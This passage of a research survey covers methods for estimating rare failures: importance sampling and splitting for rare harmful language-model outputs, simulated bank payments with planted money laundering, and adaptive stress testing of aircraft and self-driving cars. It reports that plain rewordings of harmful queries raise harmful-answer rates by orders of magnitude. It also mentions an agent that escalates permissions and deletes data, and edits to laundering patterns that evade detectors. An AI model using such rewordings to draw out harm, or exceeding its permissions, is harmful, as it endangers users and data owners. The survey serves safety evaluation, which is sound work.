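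The saving made it practical to test how rewording a query changes the probability of a harmful answer. Another language model wrote 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 queries, without trying to trick the models. Many of the rewordings changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For a query about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 for Phi-4, and from zero to 14% for Qwen2.5-7B. The lower figures deserve little trust, because nobody could check 5 in a trillion by ordinary sampling, and an estimate of zero may mean only that no harmful answer turned up among the samples.

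Because the result for one wording is a poor guide to the result for another, Angell and colleagues also forecast the highest risk in a larger set of queries. Jones and colleagues had done this too, but Angell and colleagues used estimates of harm instead of a fixed sentence. They used 30% of the rewordings to predict the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. However, a random split leaves rewordings of nearly every query in both parts, so they did not test the forecast on new questions.

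### Why reference probabilities matter

An estimate of one in a billion is hard to trust unless it can be checked against the true rate, which ordinary sampling cannot measure well for very rare events. In a sample of 10,000 answers, the lowest observable rate above zero is one in 10,000, from a single harmful answer. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 2.5 in a million to 5.6 in 10,000, so two estimates could differ by a factor of 200 and both fall within it. Even Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion strings would contain only about four occurrences of a one-in-a-billion event.

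Yang and colleagues chose events whose probabilities they could calculate more precisely. In the simplest, a given token appears somewhere in a text of up to 50 tokens. At each step a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so the researchers could add up the target's probabilities along an ordinary text:

Σ p(target | text so far), up to the target's first appearance.

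The average of this sum over many texts is exactly the probability that the target appears. If the target's probability is one in a billion at each of 50 steps, a text contributes 50 in a billion, even though the target never appears in it. For the rarest events, this averaging gave reference values with standard errors of about 1%.

The experiments covered 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion. The altered model used for importance sampling was trained without access to the reference values. The table shows what it took, compared with plain Monte Carlo, to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value. All four rows are for GPT-2 Small, and the last column includes training the altered model.

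| Event | Probability | Reduction in samples | Reduction in computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, in a text of 50 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 84,000 times | about 950 times |
| Three tokens in a set order, in a text of 10 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,090 times | 35 times |
| Three tokens in any order, in a text of 10 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 196 times | 11 times |
| Three common tokens in any order, in a text of 10 | 6.6 × 10⁻³ | 1.8 times | none; about 150 times dearer |

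For single tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the average saving in compute was more than 800-fold at every accuracy level and text length compared. Estimates for Gemma-2 also needed far fewer samples than plain Monte Carlo, but their errors were generally larger. The last row shows that training an altered model wastes compute when the event is common enough to observe directly.

The three-token events more closely resemble failures that require several things to go wrong. When the tokens could appear in any order, the altered model had to cover every order, and it needed 4,096 samples instead of the 1,152 for the fixed order. These results rely on a good training signal, which is easy to find when the event is a known token appearing. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding the delete command alone. Many of the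 resulting runs would be harmless attempts to delete data without permission, which would only waste samples. A signal that left out some way of deleting the data would be worse, because the estimate could miss those failures entirely.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, took another approach, which requires only the model's text. They asked how often a model with 8 million parameters, trained on children's stories, would write something very hard to read. They scored reading difficulty with a standard formula based on word and sentence length. Their program cuts a story at some point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favours high scores. Many repetitions produce a collection of unusual stories, which the researchers reweight to recover the original probabilities.

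With about as many generated tokens as plain sampling, the method estimated probabilities several orders of magnitude lower. But there were no independent reference values for probabilities that low, and some estimates changed substantially when the researchers doubled the length of the search. Yang and colleagues later tested the method on their own token events, giving it somewhat more computing power than their own method. It was accurate for moderately rare events but recorded no occurrences of events with probabilities below about one in 100,000. Yang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, but the events had known probabilities.

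### Copying promising cases

Two other methods from 2026 adapt splitting to language models. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers to the same prompt, pause them at set points, and group them by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. The method then copies promising answers in small groups and drops some answers from crowded ones, so that each group continues with about the same number of answers.

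Suppose 100 answers start with a weight of 0.01 each. At the first pause, 90 look harmless and ten look promising. Each group gets 50 places, so each harmless answer now has a weight of 0.9/50, or 0.018, and each promising one has a weight of 0.1/50, or 0.002. The total weight is still 1. The number of answers also stays at 100, whereas ordinary splitting can produce too many runs or leave none.

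The estimate is unbiased however the tester groups the unfinished answers, though poor grouping makes it less precise. Ideally, all the answers in a group would have the same chance of ending badly. Liu and colleagues sort them by a score or by the model's activations, which can contain early signs of an unsafe answer. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than plain Monte Carlo on several safety tasks, with both small and large models.

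Because every answer comes from the original model, a tester can also change the definition of failure afterwards and reuse the same answers. With importance sampling, however, a new definition can require a new altered model, because a model altered to produce one kind of failure may almost never produce another.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) returns to Wu and Hilton's problem of random inputs. Its method copies and adjusts activations, moving in stages towards those that would produce the target token, and multiplies the probabilities of the stages, as ordinary splitting does.

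| | Weighted ensemble | Activation-space splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Source of rarity | Chance in the answers to one prompt | Random inputs, with no chance in the output |
| What it copies | Unfinished answers | Activations |
| Source of possible bias | None from the method itself | Mismatch between the fitted and real distributions of activations |
| Result for a tester to read | Complete answers | None; the activations need not match any real input |

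Activation-space splitting can therefore help to estimate a failure rate, but it doesn't give developers an example to examine or repair.

Parulekar and Liu also found that the best method depends on how one scores errors. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, Wu and Hilton's recombination method could do better, because it tends to overestimate. That bias may suit a developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to accept, but it could cause many false alarms in other uses.

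Estimates of zero complicate such comparisons. Wu and Hilton's measure of error is infinite when the estimate is zero, so they first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to known probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that a developer wouldn't have those probabilities. Their own measure assigns a large but finite penalty to an estimate of zero.

### From one model to several agents

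None of these experiments involved agents that communicate with each other. Angell and colleagues come closest, with a formula for a conversation between a model and a simulated user, but they didn't test it.

In a group of agents, the two sources of rarity merge, because one agent's output is another's input. Intake may happen to choose an odd phrase that Payments reliably misreads. The experiment with reworded queries suggests that such small changes in wording could matter a great deal, although those queries asked for harmful content and weren't ordinary business messages. Extrapolation is also harder to justify, because Jones and colleagues assume that queries arrive independently from a fixed source, whereas agents respond to one another and may repeat a message that worked.

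Angell and colleagues' formula can be used even when some of the agents belong to somebody else. Unaltered agents don't affect the importance weight, so a tester who alters only one agent needs token probabilities only from that agent and just has to be able to run the others. However, failures that begin with a chance mistake by one of the other agents stay as rare as before.

The methods from Liu and colleagues and from Dorman and colleagues could both work without token probabilities if the tester sorted the runs by their text. But both need to resume a run many times from the same point. Resuming an unfinished paragraph is easy. With the refund shop, the tester would have to restore the order database, the payment system and every agent's memory. If another company runs Payments, the tester may have no way to reset it. The first copy of a run could then issue the refund and close the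 case, so the second would start from a different situation.

Long runs are also difficult because importance weights become more uneven as a run gets longer. The texts in Yang and colleagues' main experiments had at most 50 tokens and Dorman and colleagues' stories at most 100, while an exchange among agents can have thousands. Yang and colleagues' savings persisted between 10 and 50 tokens, but in a run of thousands the proposal would probably have to change only a few crucial messages, which the tester would first have to identify.

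Better sampling also can't correct the judge's errors. As with the detector in the refund example, false alarms can far outnumber real failures, so even a perfect estimate of how often the judge flags a run can be far above the true failure rate. Extreme scores can easily be wrong. Some of the stories that Dorman and colleagues' search rated hardest to read were hardly stories at all, with one syllable repeated dozens of times, which the formula treated as a very long word. Human readers can remove these false alarms by checking the flagged runs, starting with those that carry the most weight. To find failures the judge missed, they must also read some of the runs it passed, and a rare failure is unlikely to be among the few they have time to read.

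## Simulated bank transactions with planted crimes

A tester can measure how many failures a judge misses by planting failures in a simulation and checking the judge's findings against a complete list of them. Money laundering researchers have long worked this way. *AMLGENTEX* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025) traces such simulations back to 2012.

Money launderers move criminal income through accounts and businesses to hide where it came from. Like the refund failure, laundering is rare and involves several exchanges that can each look normal. Banks seldom release real payment records, for legal and privacy reasons, so researchers simulate them. The simulated people, companies and banks follow statistical rules, not language models, and the interaction log is a list of payments.

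### How AMLworld generates payments

*Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) describes a generator called AMLworld. It first creates people, companies and banks. People earn salaries and shop, while companies pay employees and suppliers and can own other companies. Both can hold several accounts at different banks. Statistical distributions determine who pays whom, how much and how often. The generator uses no real transactions, but some distributions come from public statistics, such as American tax data on salaries and pensions.

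A few of the agents are criminals, who earn money from nine activities, including smuggling, extortion and drugs. Their money goes through three stages. In placement, it arrives from the crime. In layering, the criminals mix it into the financial system through transfers that obscure its origin. In integration, they spend it, for example on wages or supplies for a business.

AMLworld can arrange the layering transfers in eight patterns, which it takes from an older generator called AMLSim. The launderer controls all the accounts in a pattern, sometimes through shell companies.

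| Pattern | Movement of money |
|---|---|
| Fan-out | One account pays several others |
| Fan-in | Several accounts pay one |
| Gather-scatter | Several accounts pay one, which then pays several others |
| Scatter-gather | One account pays several intermediaries, which all pay the same final account |
| Simple cycle | Money passes through a chain of accounts and returns to the first |
| Random | Money passes through a chain of accounts and does not return |
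| Bipartite | One set of accounts pays another set |
| Stack | As in bipartite, but the second set then pays a third |

AMLworld tags illicit money at its source and keeps the tag on it through later payments, even when it mixes with legitimate income. If A pays B $100 of illicit money, B passes $50 of it to C, and C passes $25 of that to D, all three payments count as laundering. Taken literally, this rule also labels payments as laundering when the people making them don't know their money came from a crime.

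Altman and colleagues released six datasets with between 5 million and 180 million transactions. The two largest cover 97 days each. Laundering accounts for 1 in 807 of the 180 million transactions in one and 1 in 1,750 of the 176 million in the other. These rates depend on the generator's settings, so they don't estimate how common laundering is in reality. Altman and colleagues note that a minor change to one parameter can shift the rate significantly.

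They do offer one comparison with real crime. A study of a large Italian bank searched for two of the patterns, gather-scatter and scatter-gather, and found about one such transaction in 21,000. In AMLworld's lower-rate dataset, the same two patterns account for one transaction in 21,440. However, the Italian figure includes only the cases the researchers found, while AMLworld's includes every case. If the researchers missed half the cases at the bank, laundering of this kind would be about twice as common there as in the simulation.

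### Why complete labels help

A label in real bank data usually records a suspicion. *Self-Organising Map Based Framework for Investigating Accounts Suspected of Money Laundering* uses transactions from the Norwegian bank DNB, whose compliance team had marked some as suspicious after careful investigation. The authorities decide separately whether a case is laundering, and the dataset doesn't include their decisions. Laundering that nobody noticed is labelled "normal".

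Labels that cover only the crimes a bank has discovered can make a good detector look bad. Suppose criminals make 100 laundering payments and the bank discovers 20. A detector that flags only those 20 gets a perfect score, while one that flags all 100 appears to raise 80 false alarms. Complete labels show that the first detector missed 80% of the crimes and the second missed none.

The disadvantage is that a detector trained on complete labels has an easier task than it would at any real bank. Östman and colleagues therefore removed some of the labels in their own simulation, and the detectors got worse. When the detectors had 60% of the labels and had to find more than 60% of the launderers, only about 15% of their alarms were correct on average.

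*KONTOGRAPH* (2026) simulates German retail payments and distinguishes the crimes committed from those confirmed. A crime is confirmed only if a simulated rule-based system flags it and a simulated investigator agrees, which takes time. A developer could train a detector on only the confirmed crimes, as a bank would have to, and then score it on all the planted crimes.

### Detector scores on AMLworld

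Altman and colleagues trained detectors on the first 60% of each dataset's transactions, used the next 20% for tuning, and tested on the last 20%. They withheld account numbers so that a detector couldn't simply memorise the criminals' accounts. They scored the detectors with F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of laundering transactions found):

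F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Some detectors combined many small decision trees and received extra information about the payment network, such as how many cycles an account belonged to. Others were graph neural networks, which learn from the network directly. The table gives F1 scores as percentages for two of each kind.

| Detector | Small, higher rate | Small, lower rate | Medium, higher rate | Medium, lower rate | Large, higher rate | Large, lower rate |
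|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (trees) | 63.2 | 27.3 | 65.7 | 28.2 | 42.7 | 24.2 |
| LightGBM (trees) | 62.9 | 20.8 | 59.5 | 20.9 | 48.7 | 17.1 |
| PNA (graph network) | 56.8 | 16.5 | 59.7 | 27.7 | not run | not run |
| GIN (graph network) | 28.7 | 7.9 | 42.3 | 3.9 | not run | not run |

Laundering is about half as common in the lower-rate versions of the small and medium datasets, and every detector scored less than half as high on them. On the medium lower-rate dataset, PNA found 20% of the laundering transactions, and 37% of its alarms were correct. Scores fell partly because a larger share of alarms is false when crimes are rarer, as in the refund example, but the laundering patterns in the lower-rate datasets also take longer to unfold.

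Altman and colleagues then tested detectors trained on higher-rate data on the lower-rate datasets. This worked well on the medium dataset, where PNA scored 36.6%, higher than when it trained on the lower-rate data. On the small dataset, PNA and XGBoost both scored zero, but PNA recovered to 27.4% after a little further training on the lower-rate data. A detector can therefore fail completely on new data from the same generator that produced its training data.

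The simulation also let researchers measure how much worse a bank is at detecting crimes when it sees only its own customers' payments. Banks generally did better when they trained a shared detector, and better still when they pooled their transactions into one network. A company that runs one agent among many has a similarly partial view, but measuring what it misses requires a log of the whole system.

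### Other agent-based generators

AMLSim simulates only layering, and only by bank transfer. Östman and colleagues criticise it because money never enters or leaves its network, and because the patterns it produces don't always match the ones the user requested.

Their own generator, AMLgentex, extends AMLSim with income, spending and all three stages of laundering. It can also give a criminal cash that the bank can't see. The criminal lives on the cash and leaves their salary in the account, where the unspent balance may be the bank's only clue.

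Someone still has to choose the simulator's settings, and criminals don't disclose how they operate. When no real data are available, AMLgentex searches for settings under which a simple detector has a false-alarm rate like the 90–98% reported for banks' rule-based systems. It also favours settings in which no single feature is enough to identify the criminals. A bank with its own data can instead match real statistics, such as the average payment and the number of accounts each account transacts with.

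*AMLNet* (Huda, Foo and colleagues, 2025) simulates Australian banking and plants each type of crime at three levels of sophistication. A simple launderer tries to avoid a reporting threshold by splitting a sum into nearly equal payments below $9,500. A sophisticated one makes four to nine payments of varied sizes over several days, with only one or two just under the threshold.

| Generator | Size of dataset | Frequency of crime | Source of the crimes |
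|---|---|---|---|
| AMLSim | 1.3 million transactions | 1 in 762 transactions | Planted layering patterns |
| AMLworld, largest two | 180 and 176 million transactions | 1 in 807 and 1 in 1,750 transactions | Planted patterns and criminals' spending |
| AMLgentex | 100,000 accounts at 12 banks | 1,850 accounts | Planted patterns, some involving cash |
| AMLNet | 1.1 million transactions | 1 in 625 transactions | Planted patterns at three levels |
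| SynthAML | 20,000 alerts, over 16 million transactions | About 17% of alerts reported to the authorities | Statistics of real alerts |

### A generator fitted to real alerts

SynthAML, the last entry in the table, comes from a statistical model and has no simulated criminals. In *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods*, Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues (2023) fitted the model to 20,000 alerts from the Danish bank Spar Nord. Each alert came with up to a year of the client's transactions and the bank's decision to report the client to the authorities or dismiss the alert.

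The model is a Gaussian copula, which separates the distribution of each column in a table from the relationships between columns. Let F(x) be the share of values in a column that are no larger than x, and let Φ be the same function for the standard bell curve. The program converts every value to

z = Φ⁻¹(F(x)).

For example, a payment larger than 97.5% of the others becomes 1.96, because 97.5% of the bell curve lies below 1.96. The program measures the correlations between the converted columns, draws new values with the same correlations, and converts them back with x = F⁻¹(Φ(z)).

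To link alerts to transactions, the program first fits such a model to the transactions behind each alert. It adds the model's parameters to the alert's row as extra columns and fits a second model to the extended table. It can then draw an artificial alert from the second model and use the alert's parameters to generate its transactions.

Real payments often cluster at round sums such as 100 or 200 kroner, but the process lost most of these clusters and made cash transactions too common in the synthetic data. A more serious limitation for studying interactions is that each record includes a payment's time, direction, type and size but not the other party, so researchers cannot find cycles or fan-outs in the data.

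An agent-based generator can follow money between accounts and banks, and it can include crimes that no bank has ever recorded. It can also simulate hypothetical situations, such as a change in banking law. SynthAML can't do this, because it only reproduces relationships in the alerts it was fitted to. Its labels contain the bank's mistakes, and it leaves out clients who never triggered an alert.

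On the other hand, Jensen and colleagues didn't have to guess how launderers behave. If reported clients tend to combine large cash deposits with foreign transfers, a fitted model can learn the connection even if nobody had thought of it, whereas the modeller of an agent-based simulation would have to think of it first. But SynthAML gives no better estimate of how often crime occurs. Its share of reported alerts is much higher than at real banks, partly because of how Jensen and colleagues sampled them.

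### Training on synthetic data and testing on real data

A direct test of synthetic data is to train a detector on them and compare its performance on real records with that of the same kind of detector trained on real data. A small gap means the synthetic data contain most of what the detector needs for that task.

Jensen and colleagues ran this test with six detectors, which they trained on alerts from 2020 and tested on real alerts from 2021. The scores below are the chance, in per cent, that a detector ranks a randomly chosen reported alert above a randomly chosen dismissed one, so guessing would score 50.

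| Detector | Trained on synthetic alerts | Trained on real alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 64.5 | 74.8 |
| LightGBM | 63.1 | 75.6 |
| Random forest | 58.9 | 75.0 |
| Neural network | 58.4 | 66.5 |
| Support vector machine | 54.9 | 67.6 |
| Decision tree | 52.3 | 56.4 |

The two best detectors trained on synthetic data beat guessing by a little over half as much as they did when trained on real data. For the random forest, the fraction was about a third. Even these results may be slightly too high, because Jensen and colleagues fitted the generator to all the alerts, including those from 2021.

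They conclude that performance on SynthAML can transfer to the real world, noting that the synthetic-trained detectors ranked in the same order on synthetic and real test alerts. This ranking would help a developer who had only synthetic data for training, but it would be less useful for choosing a detector to train on real data later. The random forest looked mediocre in the synthetic results, but it was almost as good as the best detector when trained on real data.

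Less evidence of this kind exists for the agent-based generators. Altman and colleagues tested their detectors on AMLworld data and warn that performance may not carry over exactly to real data. Huda and colleagues report that their detector also worked on SynthAML, but they first retrained it on SynthAML, which is itself synthetic. They describe evaluation on real bank data as an open challenge.

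### Learning the generator instead of the crime

The main objection to planted crimes is that a detector may learn to recognise how the researchers planted them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *TransXion* that detectors can score well on fixed patterns yet miss the varied and changing methods of real launderers. A detector can also exploit an artefact, an accidental difference between criminal and ordinary agents. If a tester planted failures in the refund shop by having Intake send shorter messages, a detector could score well by flagging short messages.

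*Machine Learning for Tangible Effects* (Ouyang, 2023) describes an extreme example from a simple simulation of bank payments. A decision tree with a single test, based on an account's incoming connections, identified every suspicious account without error, which no bank could expect with real criminals.

AMLNet's results are open to the same objection. Huda and colleagues' detector had an F1 of 0.90 on AMLNet data, and they compare this favourably with the 0.657 of the best detector on AMLworld. But the two detectors were tested on different data. One of their detector's features measures runs of payments just below reporting thresholds, a trick their generator plants. They also use detection results to check that the planted patterns are detectable and to adjust the generator. These choices make a high score much less surprising.

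Chen and colleagues ran the same detectors on several datasets. XGBoost, using only the details of individual transactions, had an F1 of 0.92 on AMLSim, 0.40 on AMLworld, 0.24 on their own dataset, TransXion, and 0.19 on SAML-D. But graph neural networks scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on SAML-D. These differences suggest that a detector's score depends heavily on which clues a generator happens to leave in the data.

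One remedy is to vary the crimes. About four-fifths of the laundering transactions in AMLworld's large lower-rate dataset follow none of the eight patterns, because they are criminal spending disguised as ordinary business. *KONTOGRAPH* has an evasive version of each crime, with longer delays, new accounts and smaller sums. *Tide* (2026), another generator, lets users change both the pattern and the timing of payments. But people still have to write the rules for all these variations.

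Östman and colleagues tested how well detectors work when launderers change their methods. Their simulated launderers used three patterns for the first half of the period and then switched to others. Detectors trained on the first half got worse as the test period moved later, then improved for a while because the new patterns began with a familiar fan-in or fan-out. They got worse again as the unfamiliar later stages became more common. Training on planted crimes can therefore help detect new crimes that share a recognisable part with the old ones, though the benefit may be temporary.

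Another remedy is to let simulated criminals adapt. Chen and colleagues built a program that edits laundering patterns by adding intermediaries, splitting or merging accounts, and changing amounts and times. It learns from a detector's scores which edits make the crimes harder to find. On AMLworld data, these edits reduced a graph neural network's F1 from 0.64 to 0.50 and XGBoost's from 0.40 to 0.38. When the program learned from a tree-based detector instead, the graph network's F1 fell further, to 0.48, so the edits don't work only against the detector the program learned from. Edits by a language model without this feedback made the crimes easier for XGBoost to find.

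This program still starts from known laundering patterns and can make only four kinds of edit, so it is unlikely to invent a fundamentally new crime. Chen and colleagues also treat low detection scores as a sign of realism, but a dataset can be difficult because its criminals behave in ways that no real criminal would. AMLgentex lacks even this kind of adaptation, and Östman and colleagues acknowledge that its criminals don't learn from being caught.

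Researchers can also calibrate the simulation against real data. *Hybrid Data can Enhance the Utility of Synthetic Data* (2025) takes a related approach by adding real public indicators for each country to synthetic transactions. Calibration can make ordinary payments more realistic, but it is much harder to apply to the crimes. For instance, AMLgentex matches a bank's false-alarm rate, but very different kinds of laundering could produce that rate.

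This weakness may not show up in realism scores. Huda and colleagues combine several comparisons with reference data into an overall score of 0.75 for AMLNet. They report 0.71 for the component that measures realistic behaviour, but the numbers printed for it add up to 0.81. Even a correct overall score would be a poor measure of how realistic the crimes are, because most of the comparisons cover all transactions together. In AMLworld's large lower-rate dataset, laundering makes up less than 0.06% of transactions, so a generator could get all the laundering wrong and still match the overall statistics almost perfectly.

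## Failure search in simulated road and air traffic

Planted crimes show whether a detector finds what its designers anticipated. Engineers who test aircraft systems and self-driving cars also want to find failures that nobody anticipated, so they use a program to search for them in a simulator. The simulator contains the system under test, its surroundings and a definition of failure, and the program looks for a sequence of events that ends in a failure.

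Ordinary driving produces too few crashes for finding rare failures. *Exiting the Simulation* (Chakra, 2022) cites an estimate that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and perhaps hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system can fail. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes this search as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which a decision-maker picks an action at each step, the situation changes, and the decision-maker receives a reward. The search program is the decision-maker, and its actions are disturbances, such as a change in a pedestrian's speed or an error in a sensor reading. The system under test responds to each disturbance as it normally would.

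| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The system fails | 0 |
| The run ends without a failure | A very large penalty |
| Any other step | The logarithm of the disturbance's probability |

Each disturbance's reward is the logarithm of its probability, so the rewards add up to the logarithm of the disturbances' combined probability. If a crash requires two disturbances with probabilities 0.1 and 0.01, the rewards are −2.3 and −4.6, which add up to −6.9, the logarithm of 0.001. Any failure gets a higher total than a run without one, and the most probable failure gets the highest total.

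The program can search in several ways. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of the disturbances it has tried. At each branching point it picks the disturbance with the highest value of

average reward + c × √(log N / n),

where N is the number of times the search has reached that point and n is the number of times it has tried that disturbance there. The second term is large for disturbances with few trials, so the search keeps exploring, and c controls how much. Deep reinforcement learning instead trains a neural network to choose disturbances, adjusting it after each batch of runs towards choices that earned more.

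Ritchie Lee and colleagues first used the method in 2015 on ACAS X, a system that gives pilots instructions when aircraft approach each other. They counted it as a failure when two planes passed within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Their simulator had its own models of sensors, aircraft and pilots, so the search chose only the seeds for its random number generators. The search found a variety of failures, including one in which the pilots' responses to ACAS X brought two crossing planes too close together.

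The search finds an example of a failure but does not estimate the failure rate. If it succeeds, it finds the most likely path to failure in the simulation, but there may be very many others. If the most likely path has a probability of one in a billion and a million other paths are about as likely, the system fails about once in a thousand runs. The search can also get stuck on a path that is more likely than similar paths but not the most likely overall.

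### A car at a pedestrian crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to driving, using a deliberately simple case. A car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour on an otherwise empty road. It uses a standard formula for keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead, adapted to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as that vehicle. The car ignores anyone who has not yet stepped off the kerb.

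At each step, the search picks six numbers for each pedestrian: two for acceleration and four for errors in the car's measurements of position and velocity. The most probable value for all six is zero, which means the pedestrian keeps the same speed and direction and the measurements are accurate. Values further from zero are less probable, following bell curves whose widths the researchers chose themselves. The search loses 10,000 points for a run without a collision, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian at the end. The distance penalty lets the search learn from near misses.

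| Pedestrians | Simulator steps, tree search | Reward, tree search | Simulator steps, reinforcement learning | Reward, reinforcement learning | At fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, starting 2 m from the middle of the car's lane | 491 million | −131 | 800,000 | −62 | Pedestrian |
| One, starting 4 m away | 1.85 million | −38 | 800,000 | −1.7 | Car |
| Two, on opposite sides | 1.61 billion | −161 | 1 million | −52 | Pedestrian |

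Reinforcement learning got a better reward than tree search in every case. Koren and colleagues say it also needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search did, but their figures show 43% for the pedestrian 4 metres away. They multiplied the average steps for a single tree search by 100 to allow for repeated searches. A single tree search needed about 18,500 steps to find a crash with that pedestrian, far fewer than reinforcement learning.

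Two of the three crashes were useless to the car's designers because the pedestrian caused them. The other crash, in which the pedestrian started 4 metres away, exposed a real fault. The car noticed the pedestrian only once they were on the road, when it was too late to stop. Koren and colleagues suggest making the car watch the area beyond the kerb. But this pedestrian did little more than keep walking the same way, so a few ordinary simulations would probably have exposed the same fault.

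The reward was also only a proxy for probability. At each step it subtracted log(1 + M) rather than using the logarithm of probability, where M measures how far the disturbance is from the expected one, in units of its usual spread. One disturbance with M = 4 gives a penalty of 1.6, while four with M = 1 give a total of 2.8, so the single large one earns a higher reward. Under the researchers' own normal distributions, the four small disturbances are about 400 times as probable. Such a search may therefore report a crash as the most likely one when another is more probable.

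Each of these searches covered a single starting position. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, trained one network on a continuous range of positions and speeds for both the car and the pedestrian. Testing ten values in each of the range's five dimensions would otherwise take 100,000 separate searches.

### Repeated failures and unavoidable crashes

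In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) showed that adaptive stress testing keeps finding the same failure and finds crashes that the car could not have avoided. They demonstrated both faults at a simulated crossing with two cars and two pedestrians. The search returned 25 failures, and in all of them a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped. The search repeated itself because the reward was higher for another copy of a likely failure than for a new but less likely one.

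To encourage variety, Corso and colleagues added a bonus for crashes that differ from those already found. They divide each path into n segments, find the centre of each segment, and average the distances between corresponding centres:

D = (1/n) × Σ (distance between the two centres of segment i)

The bonus is proportional to the average of D over the stored failures. With the same number of search iterations, the results changed as follows.

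| Failure | Original reward | With the bonus for variety |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| One car comes too close to the other | 0 | 6 |

With the bonus, the search found two kinds of failure that the original search had missed, though the pedestrian still caused most of the failures it found. The bonus measures the distance between paths, and two distant paths can lead to a crash for the same reason.

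For unavoidable crashes, the researchers used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that determine who is responsible when a situation becomes dangerous. One rule sets a safe distance. For a car at speed v approaching a stationary obstacle, it is

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b),

where ρ is the response time, a is the greatest acceleration during that time, and b is the braking that follows. The new reward counts a crash only if the car broke the rules for more than a chosen share of the run.

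The researchers tested this change separately, with one car and one pedestrian. The car was blameless in the most common type of crash under the original reward. Under the new reward, it behaved improperly at some point in every crash, and for more than a quarter of the run in most of them. In one example, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

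However, the results depend on the rules' settings. Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero because their simulated car reacts instantly. At 25 miles per hour, this gives a safe distance of about 9 metres, compared with about 22 metres for a response time of one second. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, from 2025, presents a more general approach, a testing tool that separates errors by the tested agent from tasks that the environment made impossible.

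### Traffic with realistic crashes

A "most likely" failure is only as meaningful as the probabilities used to identify it, and the researchers had assumed those probabilities for the pedestrian crossing. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) instead uses recordings of a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, to model how people drive. Its simulator, NeuralNDE, uses a neural network that takes two seconds of every vehicle's movements and predicts what they will all do next.

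On its own, this network can cause far too many crashes, because it learned mostly from uneventful driving. A second network therefore changes the vehicles' movements when it sees a crash coming, but the simulator lets a certain share of the predicted crashes happen. The researchers adjust that share by repeating

new share = old share × (real crash rate / simulated crash rate)

until the two rates agree. They then adjust it for each type of crash. If sideswipes make up 30% of simulated crashes but 60% of real ones, for example, the simulator lets twice as many of them through.

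Over about 15,000 simulated hours, NeuralNDE had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. The researchers tuned the simulator to the real crash rate, so this close agreement does not show that it can predict that rate.

| Statistic that NeuralNDE matched | How the match arose |
|---|---|
| Speeds, gaps between vehicles, and when drivers give way | Learned from recorded traffic |
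| Gaps and timing in near misses | Learned from recorded traffic, with corrections to avoid crashes |
| Crash rate and types of crash | Tuned to the real figures |
| Severity of crashes | No separate tuning |

Severity is the most informative crash statistic, although it depends partly on the types of crash, which the researchers did tune. A stricter test would tune the simulator to crashes from some years and compare its crashes with those from other years.

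Few places have enough crash data for even this comparison. The Ann Arbor roundabout has the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan, nearly 200 times the average Yan and colleagues give for human drivers, and they had five years of police reports. They also simulated a roundabout in Aachen, Germany, but checked only normal driving there.

Accelerated testing applies importance sampling to traffic by having other vehicles make dangerous moves more often than they do in reality. Unlike adaptive stress testing, it can estimate how often a car would crash in realistic traffic.

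Yan and colleagues developed such methods earlier, using a simpler traffic model. They say NeuralNDE could replace that model but don't report how much testing this would save. They also warn that people may drive differently around a self-driving car than around one another. If so, the simulated traffic could become less realistic once a self-driving car joins it.

### Failure search in 2025 and 2026

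Adaptive stress testing has spread beyond aircraft and cars. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships' control systems. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), a roadmap for adaptive spacecraft, describes work on related methods at NASA centres and warns that simulations quickly produce more output than engineers can review by hand.

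Researchers now pay more attention to whether simulated failures also occur in the real system. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, combine many cheap simulations with a few expensive tests of the target system. A model trained on the expensive tests predicts how dangerous a new scenario would be, and the simulations correct the prediction:

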